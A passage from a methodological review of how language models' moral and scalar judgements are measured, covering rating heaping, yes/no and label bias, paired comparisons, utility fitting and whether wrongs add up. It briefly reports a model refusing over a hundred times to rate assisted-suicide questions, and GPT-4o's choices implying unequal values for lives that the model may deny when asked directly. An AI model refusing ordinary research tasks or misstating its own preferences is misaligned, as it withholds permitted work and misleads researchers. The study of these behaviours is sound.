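When language models answer with numbers, they tend to reuse the same few. The main comparison of ratings with paired comparisons, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), asked models to score the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 1 or 8 for most of them. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. This may be partly because some numbers are more common in training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

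Heaping can hide small differences, but it can also exaggerate them and hide large ones. If a model's ratings jump from 1 to 8 at some level of negativity, two nearly identical advertisements on either side of that level get scores seven points apart, while two very different ones on the same side get the same score.

Licht and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by weighting each score *k* by its first-token probability *P*(*k*):

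weighted score = (sum of *k* × *P*(*k*)) / (sum of *P*(*k*))

Both sums run over the scores from 1 to 9. Dividing by the second sum corrects for any probability the model gives to words that aren't on the scale. The scale stops at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens.

Suppose a model's most likely rating for each of two advertisements is "8", with a probability of 0.6. For one advertisement, "7" has a probability of 0.3 and "9" has 0.1, and for the other these are swapped. Weighting each rating by its probability gives scores of 7.8 and 8.2, which breaks the tie. But if "8" has a probability of 0.99 both times and the remaining 0.01 goes to "7" for one advertisement and "9" for the other, the scores are 7.99 and 8.01. Llama-3.3-70B was usually this confident, so weighting hardly helped. After rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, its weighted scores still clustered around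 0, 0.9 and 1.

### The test on political texts

Licht and colleagues used three sets of texts that people had already compared in pairs:

- 334 survey answers about immigration, compared for how much fear they express
- 935 US campaign advertisements, compared for negativity
- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared for grandstanding, meaning speech that takes political positions instead of seeking information

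A Bradley-Terry scale fitted to the human choices served as the reference. Five models, three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, rated the texts and judged the same pairs as people had, with each pair presented in both orders. Licht and colleagues then fitted a separate Bradley-Terry scale to each model's choices.

They compared the results with the reference in two ways, on 100 texts from each set. The rank correlation shows how well a model orders the texts, with 1 for a perfect match. The root mean squared error shows how far its scores typically lie from the reference values. These are the results for the largest Qwen model, with five worked examples in the prompt:

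| | Rank correlation, weighted ratings | Rank correlation, pairs | Error, weighted ratings | Error, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that paired comparisons are better than plain ratings, but that weighted ratings are at least as good as paired comparisons. The claim about weighted ratings holds for the order of the texts, but mostly not for the distances between them. With five examples, the three Qwen models and the smaller Llama model give 12 comparisons between the two methods. Weighted ratings had an equal or higher rank correlation in all 12, but paired comparisons had the smaller error for distances in nine.

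The second result matters because a wrongness scale is meant to measure distances, but the result has two weaknesses. The reference was a Bradley-Terry scale, which may have favoured the method that produces the same kind of scale. Also, if ratings are a curved function of Bradley-Terry values, as they often are of magnitude estimates, the curve would increase the error even if the ratings were otherwise accurate. An experimenter could estimate the curve from a small set of items with both kinds of score and correct for it.

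The result for order differs from findings with people, who usually do better with pairs. One reason may be that people find it hard to use a rating scale consistently across texts, whereas a model sees each text in a fresh prompt, so its use of the scale can't drift. The models' ratings were also about as good as experts' ratings. For the advertisements, experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the reference, and the largest Qwen model's had 0.91.

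None of the three qualities is moral, and newer models have superseded all five that Licht and colleagues tested. Weighting may also be harder to apply to current models. Licht and colleagues got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so over 90 per cent of texts lacked a probability for at least one of the nine scores. They also avoided having models write out their reasoning, because earlier research had found that this can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. Weighting may therefore add little when a model reasons before it answers.

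### The test on news reactions

In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a newer test, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash predicted people's reactions to Facebook posts from British news outlets. People had rated their own reactions from 1 to 7 on arousal (how stirred up they felt), dominance (how much in control they felt) and valence (how positive they felt). The models saw each post with a profile of the person and predicted the reaction in two ways, by rating each case directly and by comparing pairs of cases. Shi and colleagues turned the comparisons into Elo ratings.

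The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method put in the same order as the human ratings, with a tie counting as half:

| | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct ratings | 68.3 | 70.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.4, paired comparisons | 70.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, direct ratings | 68.5 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, paired comparisons | 70.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

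Paired comparisons did 2.3 percentage points better than rating prompts on average, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points. The gain was about the same for the hardest pairs, whose human ratings differed by only one point.

Some of this gain probably comes from ties. The direct ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 7, so many cases must have received the same rating. If 20 per cent of pairs were tied and paired comparisons ordered 60 per cent of those correctly, agreement would rise by two points even with no improvement on the other pairs. Weighted ratings would also break most ties, so the result is compatible with Licht and colleagues' finding that weighting closes the gap in ordering.

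The gain was also expensive. Each model made 232,009 comparisons to scale 4,926 cases, or about 47 comparisons per case.

Emotional reactions to news aren't moral judgements either. Shi and colleagues also studied something closer to wrongness, people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI assistant are. They trained a small model on comparisons by five large ones, and it predicted individual people's ratings with an average error of 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi-K3, the best of the large models they asked for ratings directly, had an error of 0.168, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The small model had also been trained for this task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about pairs.

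### When the form of a moral question changes the answer

For moral questions, there is better evidence on how much each format depends on irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the decision. The original experiment had also split the groups unevenly between the two labels, so a model that tended to choose one label could seem to favour a group, such as the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, some of the apparent preferences disappeared. They used older models such as Llama 2, but later ones have similar problems.

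In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions concerned 20 moral dilemmas, most about breaking a moral rule for a greater good. A model may answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" because it approves of the act, favours the word "yes", or favours the option listed first. Huang separated these causes by also asking "Do you oppose?" and by varying the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions.

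Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model supports the act when "yes" means support, and *p*₂ the probability when "no" means support. Then

support = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1
bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Support and bias both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30 per cent of the time and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 20 per cent of the time. Then *p*₁ is 0.3 and *p*₂ is 0.8. The first question alone would suggest clear opposition, and the second alone would suggest clear support. Together they show slight support (0.1) and a strong bias towards "no" (−0.5).

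Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. It was −0.91 when the instructions put "yes" first, and Huang's figures imply −0.49 when they put "no" first. The average, −0.70, is a bias towards the word "no", and the remaining 0.21 is a bias towards whichever word came last. With reasoning on, the overall bias shrank by 0.70.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased with yes/no answers, at −0.08. Huang then asked it to answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter meant yes. Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for "yes". With that bias, a model with no view either way would choose the "yes" letter 71 per cent of the time. But when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which could be due to chance.

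A prompt that asks which of two acts is worse avoids the pull towards "yes" or "no", but not a pull towards a position or a label. Huang's results also suggest how to correct for such pulls. The biases were large when a model was nearly undecided and vanished when it had a firm view. Huang fitted this pattern with

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where θ is the model's support for the act as measured by ratings, *m* is the size of the bias, and *s* shows how gradually the answers change as support grows. With *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, a model with no view supports the act 62 per cent of the time in one form and 38 per cent in the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99 and 97 per cent.

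In this formula, the bias is a constant shift in the log-odds. This supports averaging the log-odds over the two orders of a paired comparison, but Huang tested the formula on yes/no questions, not on pairs of acts.

### How stable graded moral ratings are

Huang measured θ with 24 versions of a rating prompt. The versions differed in the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the question (how acceptable the act is, how right it is, or whether one should do it), which end of the scale was favourable, and whether the model rated the act or its alternative. Subtracting the alternative's average rating from the act's gives a value between −1 and 1.

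Across these versions, the values for a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model. The dilemmas covered a range of at least 1.35, so a change of wording rarely moved a dilemma far relative to the others. By comparison, the yes/no bias reached 0.91 in the worst model. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no such bias, even though it was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where the bias should be easiest to see.

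The choice of question accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation between versions, and the choice between a 0 to 10 and a 0 to 100 scale for only 2 or 3 per cent. Repeating the same prompt helps little, because random variation between repeats made up about a tenth of the total in the typical model, and 40 per cent of the repeated prompts got identical answers every time. With ten ratings per act, it is therefore better to use ten different wordings than to ask one question ten times, as Kirgis had to for most models.

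As a check, Huang had models describe in their own words what they would do, and a second model classified the answers. These classifications correlated at about 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced yes/no answers. So the two seem to measure much the same thing, and the serious errors come from asking a yes/no question in only one form.

One problem particular to ratings is that a model may refuse to give them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 118 times to rate a moral question on a numerical scale, and 81 of these refusals concerned assisted suicide. Leaving out the refusals could distort a scale because they are concentrated in a few topics.

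### Whether moral ratings measure only morality

A rating can be stable and still reflect something other than wrongness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they kept the grammar unchanged and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. Models rated the sentences ten at a time on a scale from −10 to 10.

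The models' moral ratings were almost unaffected. Across the models, they correlated with people's moral ratings at between 0.91 and 0.99, and with grammatical quality at about 0.05, the same as people's moral ratings did. Their correlation with the price of the object was close to zero.

When asked to rate grammar or price, some models partly rated morality instead. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, but 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano rated grammar well but made a similar mistake with prices. GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the logarithm of the real price and 0.46 with how moral the act was.

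Cho and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activity of some of the open models that separates good acts from bad ones, and reversed the activity along it while the models rated prices. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information therefore seems to have interfered with the price ratings.

This is good news for moral ratings, but the test can't detect small effects. The acts ranged from saintly to terrible, so their ratings varied widely. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 8 and the worst grammar lowered them by one point, the correlation would rise by only about 0.05. A one-point difference could still change the order of two everyday wrongs. A more sensitive test would use acts of similar severity and include qualities that people might more easily mistake for wrongness, such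 as being disgusting or illegal. Paired comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because if disgust affects a model's ratings, it could also affect which of two acts the model chooses as worse.

### Choosing a format

The cost of a scale depends on how many comparisons each act needs. In a separate test on classifying discriminatory and malicious content, Shi and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 53 comparisons per item. For the 132 vignettes, the main options would be:

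| Method | Prompts |
|---|---|
| One rating per act, weighted by probability | 132 |
| Ten sampled ratings per act | 1,320 |
| Twelve wordings of a rating prompt per act | 1,584 |
| 53 comparisons per act, in both orders | 6,996 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 17,292 |

Ratings also make it easier to add acts later, since a new act needs only its own prompts and leaves the earlier ratings unchanged. With paired comparisons, the new act must be compared with acts already on the scale. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) suggests comparing each new item with a fixed number of already scored items, which keeps the work per item constant.

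Neither format makes different models directly comparable, because models may use the labels differently and the unit of a Bradley-Terry scale depends on the model's consistency. An experimenter could include the same few reference acts in both scales and compare other gaps by measuring them against the gaps between those acts.

Paired comparisons avoid ceiling effects and heaping. They also work when a company withholds token probabilities, as long as the model's choices vary between runs. Rating one act at a time avoids bias towards the act presented first, but reversing the ends of the scale can change the ratings. In Huang's tests, this reversal alone accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation between versions.

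An experimenter could combine ratings and paired comparisons by having the model rate every act in twelve wordings, then compare each act with the five above it and the five below it in the resulting ranking. For the vignettes, this would take about 2,900 prompts, a sixth of the number needed to compare every pair in both orders. Most comparisons would be between acts with similar ratings, where choice probabilities are most informative about the distance between them. Adding some randomly chosen pairs would show whether any act was far out of place in the ranking.

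## Scales fitted to models' choices, and whether wrongs add up

Researchers have fitted scales to language models' choices in two large experiments. In one, the models compared states of the world. In the other, they compared people who were each described by two acts, to test whether a model's judgement of several acts can be predicted from its judgements of single acts. If it can, the trade-offs between acts give more information about how far apart the acts are on the scale.

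### A scale for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

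Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own mean and spread, and called the mean the outcome's utility. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they began with a random selection. After each fit, they added pairs whose outcomes had similar means and few comparisons so far.

The larger models' preferences were quite consistent. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled three outcomes at random, the probability that a model's choices formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) was below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were made by coin toss. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with 136 to 168 outcomes per topic and held out 5 per cent of the pairs to test the fit.

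Accurate predictions support a ranking of outcomes, but not the distances between them. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean, so any change to the means that keeps their order would give the same accuracy. The low rate of circular preferences also supports only a ranking. A low rate is fairly easy to achieve when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid strike, because few judges would waver between them.

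Lotteries provide a better test of the distances. The models compared lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, with other outcomes, so each lottery got its own fitted utility. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this should equal the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $100 has a utility of 4, the lottery should have a utility of 2. Squaring all three utilities would keep their order but fail the test, because the lottery would have a utility of 4 and the prizes would average 8.

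The average error in this test shrank as models became more capable. The same trend appeared when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election, so the result doesn't come only from arithmetic with stated odds. This is some evidence that the larger models' utilities have meaningful intervals, though some error remained. The same test would work for wrongness, using choices between a minor wrong that is certain and a small risk of a serious one.

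The utilities measure how good or bad outcomes are, not how wrong actions are. An asteroid strike is one of the worst outcomes on the list, but nobody does anything wrong. Someone could also think it wrong to kill one person to save five and still prefer the outcome in which five people survive.

The experiment also shows how position bias can hide small differences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. As support for this, they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities predict held-out choices much better. But a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when the preference is weak. Under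 either explanation, a range of sums may tie with the car, and the averaged choices can't show which sum in that range the model values equally.

### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate how much of one good a model would give up for another. For a good X, such as lives in a particular country, they obtained utilities for several quantities *N* and fitted the curve

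*U*(X, *N*) = *a*(X) × ln *N* + *b*(X)

They dropped goods for which the curve fitted poorly. To find how many units *M* of good Y are worth *N* units of X, they set the two utilities equal:

*a*(Y) × ln *M* + *b*(Y) = *a*(X) × ln *N* + *b*(X)

By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

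Part of this calculation requires only a ranking of outcomes. If a model is indifferent between one life in Japan and ten in the United States, the two outcomes have equal values on every scale that represents its choices. An experimenter could look for this point of indifference directly by varying the number of American lives until the model chooses each option half the time.

The fitted curve needs more than a ranking, because it uses the distances between utilities to estimate quantities that nobody asked about. Suppose the utilities are 1 for ten American lives, 2 for a hundred and 1.5 for one Japanese life. The ranking alone shows that one Japanese life is worth between 10 and 100 American ones, and the curve puts it at 32. Squaring the utilities keeps the ranking but changes the estimate to 26. The estimate changes much more outside the tested range. If one Japanese life has a utility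 of 3, the curve gives 1,000 American lives before squaring and about 4,600 after.

A single rate also requires the two curves to have the same slope. Suppose the slope is 1 for Japan and 0.8 for the United States, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life is then worth 18 American lives, but a hundred Japanese lives are worth about 5,600, or 56 each. A rate such as "ten for one" can therefore describe a model's choices at one quantity and be far off at another.

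Rates may also depend on the type of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce a model's average answers to several types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and finds that it cannot. When no single function fits, at least one type of question must be measuring the model's preferences incorrectly. An exchange rate between wrongs would need the same check, for example by comparing the rate implied by a model's choices with the rate it states when asked how many thefts are as bad as one assault.

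### How people combine two deeds

Exchange rates between quantities of the same wrong do not show how a judge combines different wrongs. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked students to rate how wrong it would be to do both acts in a pair, such as pocketing a tip left for the waitress and poisoning a neighbour's dog because its barking is annoying. In the first experiment, 100 students rated 25 pairs, made by combining each of five acts with each of five others. In the second, 38 students rated 64 pairs.

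If people add up the wrongness of two acts, or average it with fixed weights, replacing one act with a worse one should raise the rating by the same amount whatever the other act is. In fact, the replacement made less difference when the other act was serious, even though the predictions of these rules had correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 with the actual ratings. In the first experiment, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern. The rating of a pair was closer to that of the worse act than an average would be, especially when the two acts differed greatly.

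The pattern could have come from the rating scale, because a pair that includes poisoning a dog leaves little room for a higher rating. Birnbaum removed all pairs with either of the two worst acts, but the pattern remained. It also remained in the second experiment, whose scale had more room at the top, including the label "extremely evil". Ratings of pairs of similarly serious acts also rose in a straight line with the ratings of the single acts, whereas a compressed scale would have produced a curve.

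Riskey and Birnbaum extended this to people who had done both good and bad deeds in *Compensatory effects in moral judgment* (1974). According to Zhang and colleagues, the worst deed dominated the judgement and good deeds only partly made up for it.

### The Moral Composition Arena

Zhang and colleagues built the Moral Composition Arena to run a similar test on language models. After rating the 229 acts individually, they chose 20, one for each combination of five moral foundations and four levels: extreme wrong, minor wrong, minor virtue and extreme virtue. They then paired each act with every act from a different foundation, which gave 160 profiles of people, each described by two acts.

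Ten models from nine providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged which of two people was morally better. Each model compared 1,200 pairs of profiles, with every profile appearing in 15 comparisons. Including comparisons of single acts, the models made 29,134 choices. Zhang and colleagues calculated an Elo rating for each profile and compared it with the sum of the ratings of its two acts.

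On average, the sum explained 73 per cent of the variance in the profile ratings. This shows that both ratings measure something related, but not that the models add. If the four levels have values of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the sum explains 72 per cent of the variance in verdicts across the Arena's grid even for a judge who looks only at the worse of the two acts. The comparison isn't exact, because noise in the Elo ratings lowers the models' figure, but it illustrates Birnbaum's warning that any rule in which both acts usually matter will correlate highly with the sum.

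A more specific test compared two groups of profiles with almost identical average sums, 2,119 and 2,120. One group combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car but also having drinks with a colleague during work hours without telling the boss. The other combined two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. If the models simply added the ratings, the groups should have done equally well.

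Instead, the profiles with an extreme virtue scored 35 Elo points higher on average (95 per cent interval 24.5 to 43), and the difference was positive in all ten models. Under the usual Elo formula, a 35-point lead corresponds to winning 55 per cent of comparisons, so the effect is modest. Similarly, two minor wrongs were rated better than an extreme wrong combined with a minor virtue, although the sums in this comparison were less closely matched.

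The profile ratings were also less spread out than the sums. When the sum rose by 100 points, the profile rating rose by 86 on average, a slope of 0.862. To measure how much of this came from the Elo procedure, Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge who always adds exactly. The simulated slope was 0.973 instead of 1, and correcting for this raised the models' average slope to 0.889.

The remaining compression is hard to interpret. Random errors in the ratings of single acts flatten the slope, and the simulated judge, unlike the models, made no random choices. A model that is less consistent when comparing longer descriptions would also produce smaller Elo gaps, even if it weighed the acts the same. Zhang and colleagues say that the corrected slope describes the Elo scales and doesn't estimate how strongly a model weighs each act.

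### The comparison with people

Zhang and colleagues also gave 25 people a questionnaire that included ten selected comparisons. In five of them, one profile had a much higher sum, for example two extreme virtues against two minor ones. People chose the same profile as the models 91 per cent of the time. In the other five, one profile combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. People agreed with the models in 78 of 125 choices, or 62 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 76 per cent, so they may have been evenly split. In each of the ten comparisons, all ten models' ratings favoured the profile with the higher average rating.

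This doesn't show that people add up wrongs while models don't, because the sums were nearly equal according to the models' ratings of the acts, and people may value the same acts differently. Agreement is also easier to get among the models than among people, because each model's profile ratings combine many choices, while each person made one choice per comparison.

The wording also matters, because the Arena's question is about the person, and rescuing strangers from a burning car is strong evidence of good character even if the rescuer drinks at work. A model could therefore judge the person by the most informative act and still add up wrongness when asked how wrong several acts are together. Birnbaum's 1972 question was about the acts, so it is the better starting point for a wrongness scale.

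Zhang and colleagues also calculate exchange rates between moral foundations, by numbering the four levels −2, −1, 1 and 2 and comparing how much each step changes the profile rating. They find that one step of authority is worth 1.82 steps of care. But the extreme wrong for authority is a member of the clergy sexually abusing minors for years, while the one for care is throwing a cat across a room. The steps for care may look small because of this choice of acts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on it.

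### Combination rule or uneven spacing?

The 35-point difference could come from how the models combine acts, or from uneven spacing in the Elo ratings of the single acts. Each act had only about 15 comparisons, so the rating of an act that wins nearly all of them barely reflects how far ahead it is, and Elo can place extreme acts too close to minor ones.

A judge who adds perfectly would then produce both of the Arena's findings:

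| | Elo rating of the act | Value the judge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue | 1,160 | 10 |
| Minor virtue | 1,060 | 3 |
| Minor wrong | 960 | −3 |
| Extreme wrong | 860 | −10 |

An extreme virtue and a minor wrong have the same Elo sum as two minor virtues (2,120), but the judge's own totals are 7 and 6, so the judge prefers the extreme virtue with the minor wrong. Two minor wrongs have the same Elo sum as an extreme wrong and a minor virtue (1,920), but the judge's totals are −6 and −7, so the judge prefers the two minor wrongs. The models had the same preferences in both comparisons.

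Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out uneven spacing in several ways. When they modelled the profile rating as a flexible curve of the summed ratings instead of a straight line, the difference stayed at 35 points. When they compared only profiles whose sums were within 20 points of each other, the difference was 40 points. But the two profiles in the example above have identical sums, so any curve applied to the sum gives them the same rating and can't correct an error in the ratings of the separate acts. Zhang and colleagues don't fit the curve that would correct it, which would apply to each act's rating before the addition and turn 1,160 into 10, 1,060 into 3 and 960 into −3.

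They come closer by removing acts that won or lost every comparison with other single acts. This happened in 24 of the 200 combinations of a model and an act, and 20 of the 24 involved extreme acts. Without these 24 combinations, the difference rose to 43 points, which counts against the idea that a few acts at the very end of the scale cause the whole effect. But an act that won 14 of 15 comparisons stays in the analysis, and it can have almost the same problem.

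The simulated judge doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues used each model's Elo ratings as the values the judge adds, so the simulation assumes the spacing is right. They also point out that the simulated judge determines only an order. To test the alternative, an experimenter could give the judge values like 10, 3, −3 and −10, run both stages of the Arena and see whether a difference of about 35 points appears.

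### Measuring the acts and the rule together

Additive conjoint measurement avoids the circularity by estimating the values of the acts from the combinations themselves. Suppose a model judges an assault plus a small lie to be exactly as wrong as a theft plus a big lie. If wrongness adds up, then

*v*(assault) + *v*(small lie) = *v*(theft) + *v*(big lie)

where *v* is the value of each act. The gap between the assault and the theft must therefore equal the gap between the two lies. With enough such trade-offs, an experimenter can build an interval scale from order and ties alone. The method therefore works even for a judge who always gives the same answer, for whom ordinary paired comparisons can't provide distances.

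The addition has to be correct, but the order of the combinations can show when it isn't. Suppose A, B and C are three possible first acts, and X, Y and Z three possible second acts. If A with Y is worse than B with X, and B with Z is worse than C with Y, then A with Z must be worse than C with X. This follows from adding the two inequalities

*v*(A) + *v*(Y) > *v*(B) + *v*(X)
*v*(B) + *v*(Z) > *v*(C) + *v*(Y)

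and cancelling *v*(B) and *v*(Y), which appear on both sides. A judge who reliably breaks this condition isn't adding, whatever values the acts have.

A simpler violation is a crossover, in which the better of two items becomes the worse one when both are combined with the same third item. Birnbaum (1974) reports an example with adjectives in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*. People generally liked a self-confident person more than a shy one, but they liked a self-confident and malicious person less than a shy and malicious one. Birnbaum suggests that the self-confident person may seem more likely to act on the malice. Adding fixed values for the adjectives can't produce both results, whatever those values are.

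The Arena's grid is well suited to such tests because it includes every combination of acts from different foundations. An experimenter could fit the single-act choices and the profile choices together:

log-odds of A over C = *v*(A) − *v*(C)

log-odds of A and B over C and D = *k* × (*v*(A) + *v*(B) − *v*(C) − *v*(D))

Here *v* is higher for better acts, since the Arena asks who is morally better, and *k* allows for a difference in consistency between the two tasks. The next step is to compare this fit with less restrictive ones:

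| Simplest version that fits | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One value per act, used in both tasks | The model adds, and uneven Elo spacing caused the 35-point difference |
| One value for the act alone and another for the act in a profile | Values within profiles add up, but acts count differently in combination |
| A separate value for every profile | The model doesn't add the values of the acts |

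Only the middle and bottom rows would support the claim that an extreme virtue counts for more in a profile than alone. Zhang and colleagues have released the choices, so this analysis wouldn't need new prompts. But with one answer per pair, there might not be enough data to distinguish the three versions for each model. The first row also depends on the Bradley-Terry curve, because using a different curve to convert distance to probability would change the spacing of the single acts.

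### When rescaling makes the sums work

A good additive fit does not prove that a judge adds wrongs together. Suppose a judge compares the worst act in each set first and looks at the other acts only to break a tie. If four acts have wrongness values of 1, 3, 9 and 27, adding the values ranks the sets in the same order, because the worst act always outweighs any two milder ones combined. An additive model would therefore fit this judge's choices perfectly.

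In 1971 Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky argued that if rescaling the answers can make them additive, researchers should keep the additive rule and attribute the original discrepancy to the response scale. Birnbaum objected that this assumes the rule it is supposed to test. In his first experiment on adjectives, 300 students rated how much they would like people described by two traits. The ratings weren't additive, but rescaling them removed most of the discrepancy, so the ratings alone couldn't show whether the additive rule or the response scale was at fault.

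His solution was to ask about differences. Students compared two people, each described by two adjectives, on a scale from 1 to 9 on which 5 meant liking both equally and higher numbers meant liking the second person more. Here are two of the average ratings:

| First person | Second person | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| phony and mean | phony and trustworthy | 6.34 |
| sincere and mean | sincere and trustworthy | 7.46 |

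In both rows, "trustworthy" replaces "mean". This replacement made more difference for a sincere person than for a phony one. If impressions added, it would make the same difference for both, and the two ratings would be equal. Stretching or compressing the scale while keeping the ratings in order can't make 6.34 and 7.46 equal, so uneven spacing in the ratings doesn't explain the effect. The effect also fits the earlier result for wrongs, where the second act mattered less alongside a serious one. According to Mellers and colleagues (1992), later tests also failed to support the idea that people average the information but use the response scale unevenly.

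An experimenter could run the same test on a language model by asking two questions. How much worse are an assault and a theft than an assault and a lie? How much worse are a broken promise and a theft than a broken promise and a lie? If wrongness adds up, both differences equal the gap between the theft and the lie. The Arena's existing choices can't be used for this comparison, because Zhang and colleagues left out all pairs of profiles that share an act. Choice probabilities would be a poor substitute for graded answers, since a model will nearly always choose the theft over the lie when everything else is the same.

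### Adding or averaging

The Arena also can't distinguish adding from averaging, as Zhang and colleagues note. Every profile has two acts, so the average is always half the sum and puts the profiles in the same order. In the joint fit, *k* would absorb the factor of one half.

Adding and averaging can rank people differently when the number of acts varies. Suppose an assault has a wrongness of 9 and a small theft 3. Including the theft raises the total to 12 but lowers the average to 6. A judge who averages would therefore rate someone who committed only the assault as worse than someone who committed both. Birnbaum's 1974 paper reports that experiments of this kind on impressions of people supported averaging. If a language model also averaged, the sum of its wrongness values would poorly predict how it judges several offences together.

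*Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021) uses a design that could separate these rules. People judged whether they would accept a new vaccine, given information about its price, risk or effectiveness alone, in pairs or all together. The results ruled out both addition and averaging with fixed weights, and favoured a rule in which the weights depend on how the pieces of information compare with each other. An experimenter could study wrongs in the same way, using three lists of acts and presenting one, two or three acts at a time. Comparing single acts with pairs would show whether a minor wrong makes a serious one look better or worse, and the sets of three would show whether the same rule holds for three acts.

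## Tests of transitivity in models' judgements

Before measuring how far apart a model places two acts, an experimenter needs to know whether the model's choices put the acts in a consistent order. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no wrongness scale can represent all three choices. Several groups have tested models for such cycles. Some found that cycles are rare and others found that most models fail the test, but these findings can both be correct.

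### Seven acts at a time

Wasson and colleagues ran the most direct test of transitivity in moral judgements. They took 42 scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and sorted them into six blocks, from those Americans had rated most wrong to those they had rated least wrong. Each block has one scene for each of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In the fourth block, for example, a driver swerves to run over a squirrel (physical care), a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body (sanctity) and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

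Seven acts make 21 pairs. The researchers ran each pair in both presentation orders and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the first token. This gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model, one for each combination of block and order, and 60 sets across the five models.

The researchers tested each set against three descriptions of an orderly judge:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the judge follows at least half the time in every pair, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity.
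- The high certainty model requires the judge to follow that ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair.
- The general random utility model requires a mixture of orderings.

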